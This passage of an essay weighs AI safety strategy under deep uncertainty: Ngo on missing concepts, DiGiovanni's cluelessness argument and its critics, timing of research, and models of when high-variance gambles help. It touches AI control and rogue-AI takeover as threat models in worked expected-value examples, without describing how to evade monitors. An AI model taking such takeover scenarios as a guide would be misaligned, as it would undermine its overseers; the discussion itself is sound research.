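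Ngo suspects that social incentives also play a part, because people quickly gain influence by arguing that others should worry about something, while trying to understand it deeply is harder and riskier. Wei Dai's *Legible vs illegible AI safety problems* (2025) gives a different reason for working on what people don't yet understand. Company leaders are unlikely to release an AI system while they can see an unsolved problem, so solving that problem may mainly bring AGI closer. But they may well release a system if they can't see what is wrong with it. If Dai is right, a concept that made such a problem visible could be useful before anyone had solved it.

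### Whether poor concepts caused past reversals

Ngo wants deeper understanding mainly because of what Bostrom called crucial considerations, ideas that can reverse a conclusion about what does good. He notes that many people admit the AI safety movement sped up the development of AI, and that work on AI governance turned the current US administration against safety. He says almost nobody is trying to work out how to avoid more such mistakes. He contrasts this with physics, where relativity changed what physicists mean by space and time but changed very few of the practical conclusions of Newton's mechanics.

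The strategy researcher thought the reversals came more from politics being chaotic than from poor concepts, and that predicting them might require simulating whole societies. Ngo answered that everything looks chaotic until someone understands it, as the planets' movements did before Kepler. He added that the easiest way to build a simulation is to have a good theory of what is being simulated. The researcher replied that some things really are chaotic, and agreed that nobody knows how much of politics is.

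The example of the planets doesn't quite support Ngo's argument. Their orbits are also chaotic over many millions of years, and astronomers know this because they have a good theory. In a chaotic system, small errors grow quickly. If an error in describing a society doubled every month, measuring everything a thousand times more accurately would allow only about ten more months of prediction. With a better theory, we might then learn which predictions to stop making, and that could be useful in itself.

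Ngo's examples also may not involve missing concepts. Anyone could have said in plain English that warnings about powerful AI might attract people who want to build it, or that a cause associated with one party might annoy the other. People seem to have overlooked these possibilities or taken them too lightly. A theory of when movements backfire might have made people take them seriously, but so might a few capable analysts of the sort Bostrom wanted to train.

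The researcher also replied that people need a much deeper understanding to put the chance of an AI catastrophe above 90 per cent, but not to reach the far lower probability that justifies acting. Suppose a measure costs 1 unit and would halve the chance $p$ of losing 1,000 units. It is worth buying if $500p$ is greater than 1, or $p$ is above 0.2 per cent, so the decision is the same whether $p$ is 5 per cent or 90 per cent.

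The reversals Ngo has in mind are harder to deal with. Suppose the measure has a 45 per cent chance of backfiring and raising the risk by as much as it was meant to lower it. The expected benefit falls from $500p$ to $50p$, and the threshold rises to 2 per cent. If backfiring is as likely as helping, no value of $p$ is high enough to justify the measure. A low threshold is therefore a good answer to someone who thinks the danger may be small, but not to someone who thinks the measure may increase it.

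### Probabilities for vague claims

In *Why I'm not a Bayesian* (2024), Ngo rejects the idea that ideal reasoning means assigning probabilities to statements that are either true or false. He thinks truth comes in degrees, and that people should reason with whole models. For example, the claim that evolution selects for reproductive fitness is mostly true, but it leaves out group selection and doesn't distinguish genes from individuals. Giving it a probability of 95 per cent could mean that it is probably exactly right or that it is certainly nearly right, and a planner might want to act differently in each case.

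Readers of the essay disagreed about fuzzy truth values, which lie between true and false. One called them "a step in the wrong direction". Another defended them as a step in the right direction, and noted that someone who asks whether there is water in the fridge means something easy to drink, not just any H₂O. Ngo later wrote that most formal accounts of fuzzy truth seemed pretty useless to him too, and that his main point had been about models.

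Barnard complained about incomplete lists, and *Against strong bayesianism* adds that nobody yet has even a high-level language that can describe every way the universe could be. An ideal Bayesian reasoner may also be a poor guide to ordinary thought. An imaginary machine called Blockhead gives the right answer to every input we try without doing anything like reasoning.

Savage's californium example has the same kind of problem, since californium might have had no melting point at all. Philosophers' models of awareness growth describe what to do once someone has thought of that possibility, but Ngo is more concerned with how people come to think of such possibilities. By June 2026, he had published *Towards a Formal Scientific Epistemology*, which turns to Garrabrant induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them.

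### Larsen's lists

In 2026 Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, argued that people overrate Bayesian reasoning and underrate finding the right ontology, or set of concepts. He gave the example of learning calculus, when he mostly acquired concepts and then used them, rather than updating on theorems he had been unsure about. He thinks AI safety researchers have an advantage largely because they have better concepts for the future of AI than other people do.

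He considers some of their favourite concepts bad, though, including "takeoff speed", meaning how fast AI advances once it is very capable. By one definition, takeoff is slow if the economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. Larsen sees no reason to group possible worlds by this test, and would rather estimate when particular milestones will happen, such as the automation of all AI research. He also dislikes "scheming", whose meaning changes with the context, and "gradual disempowerment", in which humans slowly lose influence as AI systems take over what they do. He thinks the latter lumps together several threats with unrelated solutions. His good concepts include timelines, recursive self-improvement, AI alignment and the probability of an AI takeover.

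The sharpest reply came from a reader who agreed that ontology matters but thought Larsen would discard the useful parts of the existing one. The reader called "fast" and "slow" bad names, but said that AI safety researchers have disagreed for about ten years over whether progress is smooth or sudden, and that Larsen's milestones would replace that dispute with shallow forecasting. The reader also suggested that Larsen might not understand gradual disempowerment, which is partly about institutions that already seek influence and are distinct from the people in them. Raymond D similarly complains that a list of top problems in effective altruism reflects a habit of thinking in terms of individuals.

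Milestone dates can miss important differences between AI takeoffs. Suppose AI automates coding in 2028 and all AI research in 2030. It might be able to do half of the research by 2029, or almost none until the last month before full automation. The milestone dates are the same in both cases, but only in the first do safety researchers have a year to practise on systems that do much of the work.

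The same reader dismissed stating a probability of AI takeover as a way to signal group membership. Raising that probability from 30 to 90 per cent multiplies the odds by 21, which takes only four or five pieces of evidence that each double them. Ngo counts "alignment", one of Larsen's good concepts, among the vague ones. People who agree that concepts come first can evidently disagree about nearly every concept. Another reader pointed out that Bayesian reasoning at least has rules that someone can write down and teach.

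### Travelling in the wrong direction

One essayist extends the argument from strategy to morality and calls this "ontological longtermism". People in the Middle Ages who wanted to improve the far future might have spread Christianity, perhaps by force, to save souls. The essayist, who doesn't believe in souls, thinks these people could have reasoned well and still done harm because they were wrong about what exists.

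The essay borrows Bostrom's example of a hiker trying to walk north with a faulty compass. If she walks a distance $d$ at an angle $\Theta$ from true north, she gets $d\cos\Theta$ further north. Correcting an error of 20 degrees to 10 adds about 5 per cent to her progress, while correcting 80 degrees to 70 nearly doubles it. Beyond 90 degrees, walking faster takes her south faster. The essayist infers that if our error is large, finding better concepts does more good than refining estimates within the old ones.

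The essayist admits that nobody has reasonable bounds on $\Theta$, and recommends assuming that it is large because past errors were. But even if the error is large, people still don't know where to look for better concepts. A medieval donor who wanted better concepts for saving souls would probably have paid for more theologians. The essayist recommends physics, research on consciousness, and philosophy about the nature of value. These are sensible choices, but a discovery in these fields could easily take decades. One critic added that people may believe they have found an important truth and do harm because of it.

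### When to stop looking

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord starts from the fact that people see distant threats poorly. Someone who works early on the wrong threat can be blamed for relying needlessly on luck, even though she couldn't have foreseen the future. This is a reason to do targeted work late, when people know more. Other work is worth more early, such as choosing a direction before everyone has gone far in the wrong one, learning skills, and recruiting people who will contribute for years. Tasks that must be done in sequence, as finding a concept often must, also need to start early, because adding people at the end won't finish them.

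Suppose a researcher can spend two years training two colleagues to be as good as she is. Over ten years, the three then do 24 years of direct work in total, where she would have done 10 alone. But if only two and a half years are left, the three do a year and a half in total, and she would have done more by starting direct work at once. The two plans break even at three years.

Ord recommended giving priority to direction, skills and growth "over the next decade". That decade ended in 2024, so someone who followed his schedule literally would already have turned to targeted work. In late 2026 some well-informed people expected AI to match human experts within two or three years, and others not until about 2040. The second group can still use much of Ord's advice. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) gives a reason to lean towards planning for the first group's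 dates while the disagreement lasts. Cotton-Barratt argues that because nobody knows when each risk will arrive, people should, other things being equal, work earlier and on the risks that might come early. Work for 2029 has to happen now, even though some of the work for 2040 can wait.

AI might shorten the search for better concepts. Tom Davidson, who studies risks from advanced AI at the research group Forethought, expects it to speed up philosophy and strategy more than experimental science, which has to wait for experiments, but less than mathematics and coding. Dangerous AI could still arrive first if AI development speeds up more than the search does. Suppose a concept would take three years to find and dangerous AI is five years away. If AI makes the search three times as fast and its own development ten times as fast, the concept takes one year and the danger arrives in six months.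 Ngo also warned, in *Richard Ngo's Shortform* in August 2026, that a system built to automate alignment research would be much like one built to make AI more capable.

So the search is a good bet, roughly, when the expected time to a usable concept is shorter than the time left. To see how rough this is, suppose that a concept is equally likely to turn up in any year of searching, that dangerous AI is equally likely to arrive in any year it hasn't yet arrived, and that people need two years to put the concept to use. If the average waits are $C$ years for the concept and $T$ years for the AI, the chance that the concept comes in time is

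$$\frac{T}{T+C}\,e^{-2/T}.$$

| Average time until dangerous AI | Concept takes 3 years on average | Concept takes 8 years on average |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 26% | 14% |
| 14 years | 71% | 55% |
| 30 years | 85% | 74% |

If the alternative is to act now with the old concepts, a 26 per cent chance is enough only if the new concept would make the work about four times as effective, and a 14 per cent chance only if the work would be seven times as effective. With 14 years left, a less than twofold improvement would be enough.

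Such large improvements are possible when people don't know whether a remedy helps. In the earlier example, the measure had a 45 per cent chance of backfiring. If people had a concept that let them tell in advance whether it would backfire, they could use it only when it helped, which would make it five and a half times as valuable on average. With three years left, that improvement would justify a search expected to take three years, but not one expected to take eight.

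## The case that ignorance supports no strategy over another

People often can't tell in advance whether a measure will backfire, so a concept that let them do so would be valuable. The researcher Anthony DiGiovanni thinks this problem is far worse than most people admit. In a series of essays published in 2025, he argued that wanting to do the most good for everybody, everywhere and for all time gives someone no reason to prefer any strategy to any other. His argument covers general preparedness, high-variance strategies, targeted bets and doing nothing.

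In August 2026 the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, held *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026), which invited people to attack the argument. It drew 76 essays, according to Aldred and Tremlett's *Results* (2026). The judges awarded the ordinary prizes but withheld one of up to $50,000 because no entry had significantly changed their minds. DiGiovanni was one of the three judges, and the other two had also written about the problem, so their verdict is only weak evidence that the argument is sound.

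### The three premises

DiGiovanni's first premise is that an impartial altruist can prefer strategy A to strategy B only if she has some reason to expect that an idealised version of herself, with the same evidence but able to weigh up every consequence, would judge A better in expectation. She doesn't have to do the calculation herself. The second premise is that if she understands the consequences too coarsely, she has no reason to expect this idealised self to favour A, to favour B, or to rate them equal. The third is that her understanding is that coarse for any real choice.

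The third premise is surprising, because people choose well enough in ordinary life without foreseeing everything. DiGiovanni agrees that nobody needs to worry about the unlisted consequences of eating a sandwich, since people know roughly how digestion works and have eaten many sandwiches. But an impartial altruist also has to consider what humans or AI systems might do with other planets over millions of years, and how that would affect animals, conscious machines and perhaps aliens. She has no experience of any of this. Most of the important possibilities may be in the catch-all, and the ones on her list are vague. For example, "AI takes over" could mean a future full of suffering or one run by a system kinder than we are.

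He thinks some things still matter, such as being honest and looking after loved ones, because these values never depended on adding up consequences across the universe.

### Ranges instead of numbers

DiGiovanni objects to making a best guess because, when evidence is this poor, one precise number is no better justified than many others. He represents the altruist's beliefs by a set of probability distributions, which philosophers call imprecise probabilities. She should prefer strategy A to strategy B only if A has the higher expected value on every distribution in the set. If A does better on some and B on others, she can't compare them.

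Being unable to compare two strategies is different from finding them equally good. If they were exactly equal, any small extra benefit would settle the choice. But suppose A's advantage over B runs from −5 to +8, depending on the probability distribution. Adding a benefit of 0.1 to A changes the range to −4.9 to +8.1, which still includes zero, so the choice remains unsettled. DiGiovanni's example is an open letter in favour of pausing AI development, signed by nearly 34,000 people. Someone who has no idea whether a pause would reduce the danger shouldn't start supporting it just because the number rises to 40,000. One critic replied that he would learn something from the extra signatures. He might, but what he learned could still be far too little to settle whether to support a pause.

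One strategy can be better than another even if their ranges of possible value overlap. If A and B might each be worth anything from −100 to 100, but A is worth 1 more than B on every distribution, A is better. DiGiovanni therefore needs A to be better on some distributions and B on others. He tries to show this with an example about AI control, which means keeping AI systems that may be untrustworthy from doing harm.

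In one set of figures, which he describes as wild guesses, work on AI control lowers the chance that a rogue AI's values permanently govern the future by 2 percentage points. Of these, 1 point goes to benevolent humans, 0.1 to malevolent humans, and the rest to other outcomes, which he values at zero. The rogue AI's future is worth 0.7 and the malevolent humans' future −0.2. If the benevolent humans' future is worth 2, the change in value is

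$$-0.02\times0.7+0.01\times2+0.001\times(-0.2)=0.0058.$$

If it is worth only 0.2, the same work does harm, with a result of −0.0122, even though the work reduces the risk of an AI takeover by the same amount in both cases. In other combinations the work increases that risk, perhaps because companies that adopt control measures become complacent.

Many people will doubt that a future run by benevolent humans could be worth less than one run by a rogue AI. DiGiovanni answers that "benevolent" is a coarse label, which leaves open how much people reflect before permanently fixing their values and how well they cooperate with others. This supports using a wide range of values for the benevolent future, but it doesn't determine how wide. With the other figures held fixed, the work goes from bad to good when that future is worth about 1.4, so someone who could defend a higher minimum would know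 the work was good.

### Five ways to fill the gap

DiGiovanni considers six ways people might compare strategies despite this ignorance. The simplest is to assume that the unlisted consequences cancel out. He questions whether that assumption holds once somebody thinks of one. For example, a campaigner for the welfare of conscious AI systems might realise that public sympathy could help a hostile AI gain power. This gives her some reason to expect more unpleasant surprises, and perhaps some reason to expect pleasant ones, but it would be a strange coincidence if these reasons balanced exactly.

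That is less decisive than it looks, because a forecaster can know that tomorrow's news will change her estimate and still expect the possible changes to average zero today. DiGiovanni replies that the reasons on each side don't seem balanced today, either. The forecaster can't weigh them, and calling them equal would claim more precision than she has. His reply therefore depends on the case for using ranges instead of single numbers, and someone who thinks the forecaster should always settle on a number can reasonably still hold that the possible changes cancel out.

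Another approach is to treat the listed considerations as a sample of all considerations, and infer that a strategy that looks good on the list is probably good overall. But the sample is biased in an unknown direction, because people think of possibilities that interest them or that their friends talk about.

People might instead choose the kinds of strategy that worked in the past. The writer Brian Tomasik imagined an altruist in 1800 who promoted peace and philosophical reflection and would probably have done well by our standards. DiGiovanni replies that over those two centuries human welfare still depended on familiar economic and biological causes. Whether the altruist did well also depends on the standard used. Factory farming spread in peaceful, prosperous countries, and a missionary who wanted to save souls might think modern philosophy was a catastrophe.

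The case for simple rules is that an argument with fewer steps can go wrong in fewer places. DiGiovanni accepts this for any single effect but thinks the indirect effects may matter more in total. Suppose an action has a 90 per cent chance of producing a direct benefit of size 1, and a 1 per cent chance of producing each of 1,000 indirect effects of the same size. The expected total size of the indirect effects is 10. If 55 per cent of them are harmful and the rest are beneficial, they subtract 1 on average, which is more than the 0.9 the direct benefit adds.

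DiGiovanni regards preventing lock-in as one of the strongest approaches. If some event will soon fix the course of the future permanently, people can try to influence that event without predicting the millions of years that follow. But they still have to know which outcome is better and whether their efforts make it more likely. Suppose a project moves 10 percentage points of probability from a rogue AI to benevolent humans, and 1 point from a rogue AI to malevolent humans. If the benevolent future is better than the rogue AI's by only 0.1, and the malevolent one is worse by 2, the expected gain is 0.01 and the expected loss is 0.02, so the project is bad overall even though it is ten times as likely to help as to harm.

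### Leaving the decision to people who know more

The last approach is capacity building, which Bostrom recommended because capable people would still be useful after a discovery reversed everyone's plans. DiGiovanni's objection matters more here than anywhere else because it applies to most forms of general preparedness.

He distinguishes two kinds of capacity building by how much they change the world in the meantime. The high-footprint kind includes recruiting for a movement, spreading values, gaining influence over AI companies or governments, and trying to make civilisation wiser. Its supporters expect the future to go better if more of the people with power share their goals.

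DiGiovanni thinks "power" is too coarse a word for this argument. It could mean access to advanced AI, influence over an army, bargaining strength, or ideas that spread easily, and gaining one kind may reduce the others. Helping the United States win a race to build AI might strengthen liberal democracy while making it more likely that someone builds an AI system nobody can control. Drawing attention to a danger can also attract people who want to exploit it. This objection is strong, since a movement can gain thousands of capable members and still make its own problem worse, and Ngo says many people admit that the AI safety movement sped up AI development.

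Supporters might answer that a larger movement could correct its mistakes later. This answer fails if the mistakes are irreversible or if the people who end up with the power no longer share the founders' values.

Low-footprint capacity building is meant to avoid these side effects. A donor can save money, get to know a few influential people with very similar priorities, or do research and share it selectively. DiGiovanni accepts that this might help the donor's successors find and carry out projects that are good by the successors' own standards. But the donor has to judge the strategy by what she knows now, and she can't rule out side effects large enough to outweigh the benefit. Other donors might copy her saving and fail to fund something urgent. Research might draw her attention to a bad project, which she later chooses over what she would otherwise have done.

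These examples are weaker than the ones about movements. If the intended benefit of saving is 1 and its side effects range from −3 to +2, the total ranges from −2 to +3, so we can't tell whether saving is good overall. If the side effects can't be worse than −0.5, saving is clearly good. DiGiovanni has shown that the side effects exist, which is much easier than showing that they could be as large as the benefit. He would say that when the stakes include the whole future, even a small change could have side effects that large. But the benefit of wiser successors could then be equally large, so the size of the stakes alone doesn't determine whether saving is good.

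*Why complete cluelessness is counterintuitive to me* raises the best objection, asking why the problem should affect learning when learning works in broadly similar ways in so many fields. In reply to another critic, a defender of DiGiovanni granted that exploring first and acting later would be better if people had enough time, but said nobody knows how much time they have. That reply seems right for a research programme that might take centuries, but less convincing for a donor who delays a decision by a month to read more.

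Even low-footprint preparation has value only when somebody uses it. Yudkowsky's closed research team could work for years without publishing, but using any method it found for building AI safely would have enormous effects. The case for low-footprint work therefore depends on later people being better able to judge those effects. DiGiovanni hasn't ruled this out. Jim Buhler's competition entry, *The Train to Arbitraryland*, quotes him in a footnote as saying that with much more evidence and better models of the cosmos, people could plausibly compare some actions.

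### Whether a best guess is good enough

The philosopher Richard Chappell wrote his reply, *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness*, too late for the competition. He argues that the evidence may support a precise number even if nobody can describe a method for finding it. He also thinks we can be more confident that starting a nuclear war would be bad for the world than that all of DiGiovanni's premises are true.

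A commenter imagined an "Anti-Richard", who thinks a nuclear war would be good overall because the survivors would be more careful, or because kinder aliens would take our place, and asked why we should trust the opposite guess over this one. Chappell answered that a sceptic can ask this about any belief, including the belief that the future will resemble the past. The commenter replied that people who guess wrongly about jumping off cliffs die, so we have reason to trust human judgement about cliffs. Nobody's guesses about the next million years are corrected in this way. This seems to me the strongest defence of DiGiovanni's distinction, although it doesn't make the guess that nuclear war would be bad as arbitrary as the guess that it would be good.

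Another entrant argued that unlisted possibilities are a problem for everyone, including forecasters who do well on next year's politics. DiGiovanni accepts that the difference is one of degree, but thinks a comparison becomes useless once it depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details.

In Buhler's story, passengers ride a train towards a country where people hold beliefs no better justified than the opposite ones, and each passenger has to get off before the border. The first stop is a choice about a button that would certainly cause human extinction. Later stops involve an AI system trying to kill everyone, an American nuclear strike on Russia, and finally recruiting people to work on AI safety. Along the way, it gets harder to judge whether preventing a disaster is good, because surviving it might teach people to avoid a worse one. The narrator's guide gets off before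 the first realistic choice, but admits that she doesn't know exactly where the border is.

Because the border is blurred, DiGiovanni has to defend his claim choice by choice, and a claim about "any pair of actions" covers a great many choices. The blur doesn't show that every realistic choice is on the near side of the border.

### What can be decided with ranges

Elliott Thornley won the competition with *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions*, which accepts that probabilities can be ranges but argues that these ranges still rule out some choices. Suppose a donor can choose 45 units of good for certain, a gamble that yields 100 units only if some claim is true, or a gamble that yields 100 units only if it is false. She can say only that the claim's probability is between 10 and 90 per cent. Neither gamble has a higher expected value than the certain 45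 across that whole range. But if she tosses a fair coin to choose between the gambles, her expected value is 50 whatever the claim's probability, so she should prefer the coin toss to the certain 45.

Jesse Clifton, one of the judges, objected that once the coin has landed, the person deciding again has no reason to prefer the chosen gamble to the certain 45. If half the money does half the good, she could avoid this problem by putting half her money on each gamble, which would guarantee her 50. This is an argument for a varied portfolio, but using it requires knowing that two projects fail in opposite circumstances. Thornley suggested a quick test for finding options like the certain 45, then conceded in the comments that it didn't work.

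In *Start with Reasons, Not Global Welfare*, James Aitchison gives the example of donating £1,000 to fight malaria. There is good evidence that the donation could save a child, and Aitchison thinks this remains a reason to give even if nobody can calculate the effect on the whole future. Ville Kokko similarly argues in *The Cluelessness Horizon Argument* that we should decide based only on the consequences we can say something useful about. Kokko considers the other consequences as irrelevant to the choice as events we can't affect, because we can't act on them.

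Both face a problem about how to group the consequences. A commenter pointed out that the child may grow up to eat animals that suffered on farms. The donation looks good if we count the child and set aside all animals, but bad if we count only the animals this child will eat. Kokko could answer that both effects count because both are foreseeable, but then somebody has to weigh them against each other.

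*Bracketing cluelessness* (Clifton, 2025) gives a more exact version of the general idea, in which people set aside, or "bracket out", the consequences they are clueless about. The grouping problem affects this version too. One runner-up in the competition wanted to ask how each affected person would fare, and one judge replied in *Results* that a malaria donation seems good for some people in the far future and bad for others.

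DiGiovanni's own proposal, *Resolving radical cluelessness with metanormative bracketing* (2025), sets aside whole moral views instead of consequences. Most people give some weight to several views. Under the proposal, they should compare two actions by finding the largest groups of views that yield a verdict when combined, and follow that verdict if the groups agree. For example, someone might put 90 per cent of her weight on impartial altruism, which yields no verdict on whether to kick a puppy. She should still refrain, because the views that do yield one, such as following her conscience, forbid it.

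He thinks this probably favours helping people and animals in the near term. It might still require someone to give careful advice to a friend on an AI laboratory's safety team, because the advice takes little effort and matters greatly on some views about the far future. The proposal has a grouping problem of its own, since dividing the same moral views more finely can change which actions it allows. Under it, someone who accepts the whole argument may also have a reason to prepare for AI disasters, but that reason would be loyalty to or compassion for people alive now.

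### If the aim is only to prevent extinction this century

DiGiovanni's conclusion applies to impartial altruism and other very far-reaching values. A person who just wants humanity to survive until 2100 doesn't have to compare a human future with a rogue AI's, or consider aliens, which removes about half of the difficulty. But if she wants humanity to survive because of the good that future generations might do, she has to consider the far future too.

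A decision-maker still has to know whether a measure lowers the risk. Preventing a small AI accident in 2028 could make extinction more likely in 2040 if the accident would have led to better rules. Publicising the danger could speed up AI development. But she can put bounds on some effects, which is sometimes enough for a decision.

In the earlier comparison, general work removed 10 per cent of listed risk and a fraction $t$ of unlisted risk, while targeted work removed 15 per cent of listed risk. If $q$ is the unlisted share, general work's advantage is

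$$tq-0.05(1-q).$$

Suppose she knows only that $t$ lies between −5 and 10 per cent. If half the risk is unlisted, general work's advantage over targeted work runs from −0.05 to +0.025, and she can't choose. If a fifth is unlisted, the advantage runs from −0.05 to −0.02, so targeted work is better whatever $t$ is. This holds even if targeted work's own effect on unlisted risk could be anything in the same range. General work can't be as clearly better until somebody shows that $t$ is above zero, which requires evidence about how well preparation transfers.

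### Going ahead because nobody knows

Other people have drawn confident conclusions from the same ignorance. In March 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen wrote on his blog that nobody could predict the long-term effects of AI, just as nobody who saw the first printing presses could have foreseen theirs. He treated extinction as one distant possibility among many, and thought people should go ahead with AI.

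The blogger Scott Alexander replied that this was a "safe uncertainty fallacy", the mistake of concluding "it will be fine" from "we have no idea what will happen". If astronomers saw a huge alien ship approaching Earth, nobody would know what the aliens wanted, but few people would assume they were safe.

Treating extinction as one possibility among many also makes its probability depend on how someone divides up the future. If she counts two possibilities, extinction and survival, and gives them equal probability, extinction gets 50 per cent. If she then divides survival into 99 scenarios and gives all 100 possibilities equal probability, extinction falls to 1 per cent, even though she has learned nothing new about AI.

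Cowen's better argument was that the recent calm was going to end anyway, so people couldn't choose to keep things as they were. That is a good reply to anyone who assumes that stopping AI would be safe, but it doesn't show that going ahead is safer. Someone could add that earlier technologies mostly made people better off, while a pessimist could point to what happened to other animals when humans became more intelligent than they were. Choosing between those precedents requires claims about what AI systems will want and be able to do, and anyone who makes such claims is no longer arguing from ignorance.

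## When a wider spread of outcomes helps

Anyone who makes claims about where AI is heading also has to decide how much risk those claims justify. An ice hockey team that is a goal behind with a minute to play will often replace its goalkeeper with an extra attacker, which makes both teams more likely to score. The risk is worth taking for the trailing team because losing by two goals is no worse than losing by one, but it would be foolish for the leading team.

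A commenter on Ngo and Pace's debate applied this reasoning to AI. If people only need to reach some threshold, they should want a wide spread of outcomes when they expect to fall short and a narrow one when they expect to clear it. The commenter suggested that the two might disagree because Pace, who favoured high-variance strategies, thinks humanity is below the threshold, while Ngo thinks it is above.

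### A known threshold

Suppose we can measure how safe advanced AI turns out to be on a single scale, and humanity survives if safety reaches a threshold $T$. If safety follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the chance of survival is

$$P=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu-T}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below $z$.

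If the mean is two units below the threshold and the standard deviation is 1, the fraction is −2 and the chance of survival is 2.3 per cent. Doubling the standard deviation to 2 changes the fraction to −1 and raises the chance to 15.9 per cent. If the mean is two units above the threshold, the same doubling cuts the chance from 97.7 per cent to 84.1 per cent. The doubling leaves average safety unchanged in both cases.

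People below the threshold could even accept lower average safety in exchange for the wider spread. With a standard deviation of 2, the mean could drop another two units, to four below the threshold, before the chance of survival fell back to 2.3 per cent.

In this model, expecting to fall short means having less than a 50 per cent chance of survival. On the figures used earlier to illustrate their views, Ngo would put that chance at 40 per cent and Pace at 9 per cent, so both would be below the threshold. Doubling the spread of outcomes would raise Ngo's figure to 45 per cent and Pace's to 25 per cent. Pace would gain about three times as much from the added variance, so the commenter's explanation could be right even if both men are on the same side of the threshold.

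### An unknown threshold

A hockey coach can read the score and the clock. Nobody can read off how much safety advanced AI will require, and someone who thinks the right hypothesis is missing has a particular reason to distrust any estimate. Suppose the threshold also follows a bell curve, with mean $\bar T$ and standard deviation $\tau$, independently of how safe AI turns out to be. Survival depends on the difference between the two, and the variances add:

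$$P=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu-\bar T}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\tau^2}}\right).$$

If the mean stays two units below the expected threshold and $\tau$ is 3, doubling $\sigma$ from 1 to 2 widens the combined spread only from about 3.16 to 3.61. The chance of survival rises from 26.4 per cent to 29.0 per cent. The largest loss of average safety worth accepting for the doubling is about 0.3 units, compared with 2 units when $\tau$ is 0.

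| Standard deviation of the threshold | Survival with narrow spread | Survival with wide spread | Most average safety worth giving up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (known) | 2.3% | 15.9% | 2.0 units |
| 1 | 7.9% | 18.6% | 1.2 units |
| 3 | 26.4% | 29.0% | 0.3 units |
| 10 | 42.1% | 42.2% | 0.03 units |

Uncertainty about the threshold makes survival more likely here, because the threshold may be much lower than people expect. It also means that a deliberate gamble adds little. When $\tau$ is 3, doubling the spread helps only as much as raising average safety by about 0.3 units, which a routine programme of better testing might achieve.

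So the suspicion that nobody understands the danger weakens the threshold argument for high-variance strategies. The argument is stronger for someone confident that humanity is far below the threshold. If the mean is eight units short and $\tau$ is still 3, doubling the spread raises the chance of survival from about 0.6 to 1.3 per cent, which would be worth giving up 1.1 units of average safety. But this confidence has to come from a fairly detailed view of what safety requires, which is hard to combine with the belief that nobody has thought of the right hypothesis.

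Someone may also be unsure whether humanity is two units below a known threshold or two units above it. Doubling the spread adds 13.6 percentage points to the chance of survival in the first case and subtracts 13.6 in the second, so at even odds it makes no difference on average. If she gives the first case a 70 per cent probability, doubling the spread adds a net 5.4 points.

### Counting the chance of survival directly

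Another commenter replied that the threshold argument was incomplete, because raising the probability of survival is good whatever its current level. If projects are judged by their effect on that probability, only its average matters. A project with an even chance of raising it from 30 per cent to 50 or lowering it to 10 leaves the average at 30, so taking the risk gains nothing.

The two comments are compatible because they are about different quantities. A wider spread in safety can raise the average probability of survival, as in the increase from 2.3 to 15.9 per cent. But an estimate of a project's effect on that probability already includes this benefit, so giving the project extra credit for its high variance would count the benefit twice.

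The second commenter also suggested a model in which the level of risk might still matter. In this model, reducing the risk from 32 per cent to 16 is as hard as reducing it from 16 to 8, and an attempt to halve the risk can accidentally double it. At 32 per cent, an attempt with even odds leads to 16 or 64 per cent, which average 40, so an attempt is worth making only if its chance of success is more than two thirds.

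A risk of 90 per cent can't double, though, because it can't exceed 100. A gamble with even odds would leave it at either 45 or 100 per cent, an average of 72.5. The attempt is worth making if it has more than about an 18 per cent chance of success, because failure adds only 10 percentage points of risk while success removes 45.

### Losses that fall on other people

People with little left to lose may benefit from a bad gamble if others bear most of the losses. Economists call taking such a gamble "gambling for resurrection". Suppose a bank owes its depositors 100 and has assets of 95. If it makes only safe loans, it fails, the owners get nothing and the depositors lose 5. If it instead takes a gamble that leaves it with either 115 or 55 at even odds, the owners get 7.5 on average and the depositors lose 22.5 on average. The gamble reduces the bank's assets by 10 on average, but owners who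 care only about themselves should still take it.

An AI company that is behind its rivals can be in a similar position. Its shareholders become rich if it skips its safety tests and catches up, but if its AI system causes a disaster, they can lose no more than their shares, and the rest of the harm falls on other people.

Extinction seems different, because it would leave no one in the depositors' position. If everyone will die unless a gamble succeeds, the gamble risks nothing that anyone would otherwise have kept. But someone who is sure of this may be wrong about the threshold, and then the people who would have survived without the gamble stand to lose from it, as the depositors do. Many of them may think, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, that humanity is nowhere near extinction.

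### Harm that people can't undo

Under a threshold payoff, all failures are equally bad, which is true of hockey but often false of AI. Suppose the mean is again two units below a known threshold, and any outcome more than four units below the mean is an irreversible disaster, much worse than an ordinary failure. Doubling the standard deviation from 1 to 2 raises the chance of success by 13.6 percentage points, but it also raises the chance of disaster from almost nothing to 2.3 per cent. The wider spread is a mistake if the difference in value between ordinary failure and disaster is more than about six times the difference between success and ordinary failure.

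If the threshold is unknown, with a standard deviation of 3, the chance of success rises by only 2.6 percentage points, while the chance of disaster rises by the same amount as before. The gamble now becomes a mistake once a disaster is slightly worse than success is good. People who don't know how much safety they need should therefore be much less willing to risk very bad outcomes.

People can sometimes get a wide spread of outcomes without the disaster by making many attempts and discarding the failures. This doesn't work when a failure can't be discarded, as with published model weights.

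### When any one person can act

Too many gambles may go ahead even if everyone wants what is best for everybody. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse*, imagine several people who could each carry out the same project without the others' consent. Each estimates the project's value with some random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. The most optimistic person therefore decides for everyone. If the true value is $V$, there are $N$ people, and $F$ gives the probability that an error falls below a given size, the chance that somebody acts is

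$$1-F(-V)^N.$$

If the true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, one person has a 16 per cent chance of mistakenly acting. With four people, the chance that at least one will is about 50 per cent. In another of the paper's examples, 20 countries can each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles. With the same figures, the chance that at least one would wrongly do so is 97 per cent.

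High-variance projects are especially exposed to this because their value is hard to judge. If the standard deviation of the errors is 2 instead of 1, the chance that at least one of the four people acts rises to 77 per cent.

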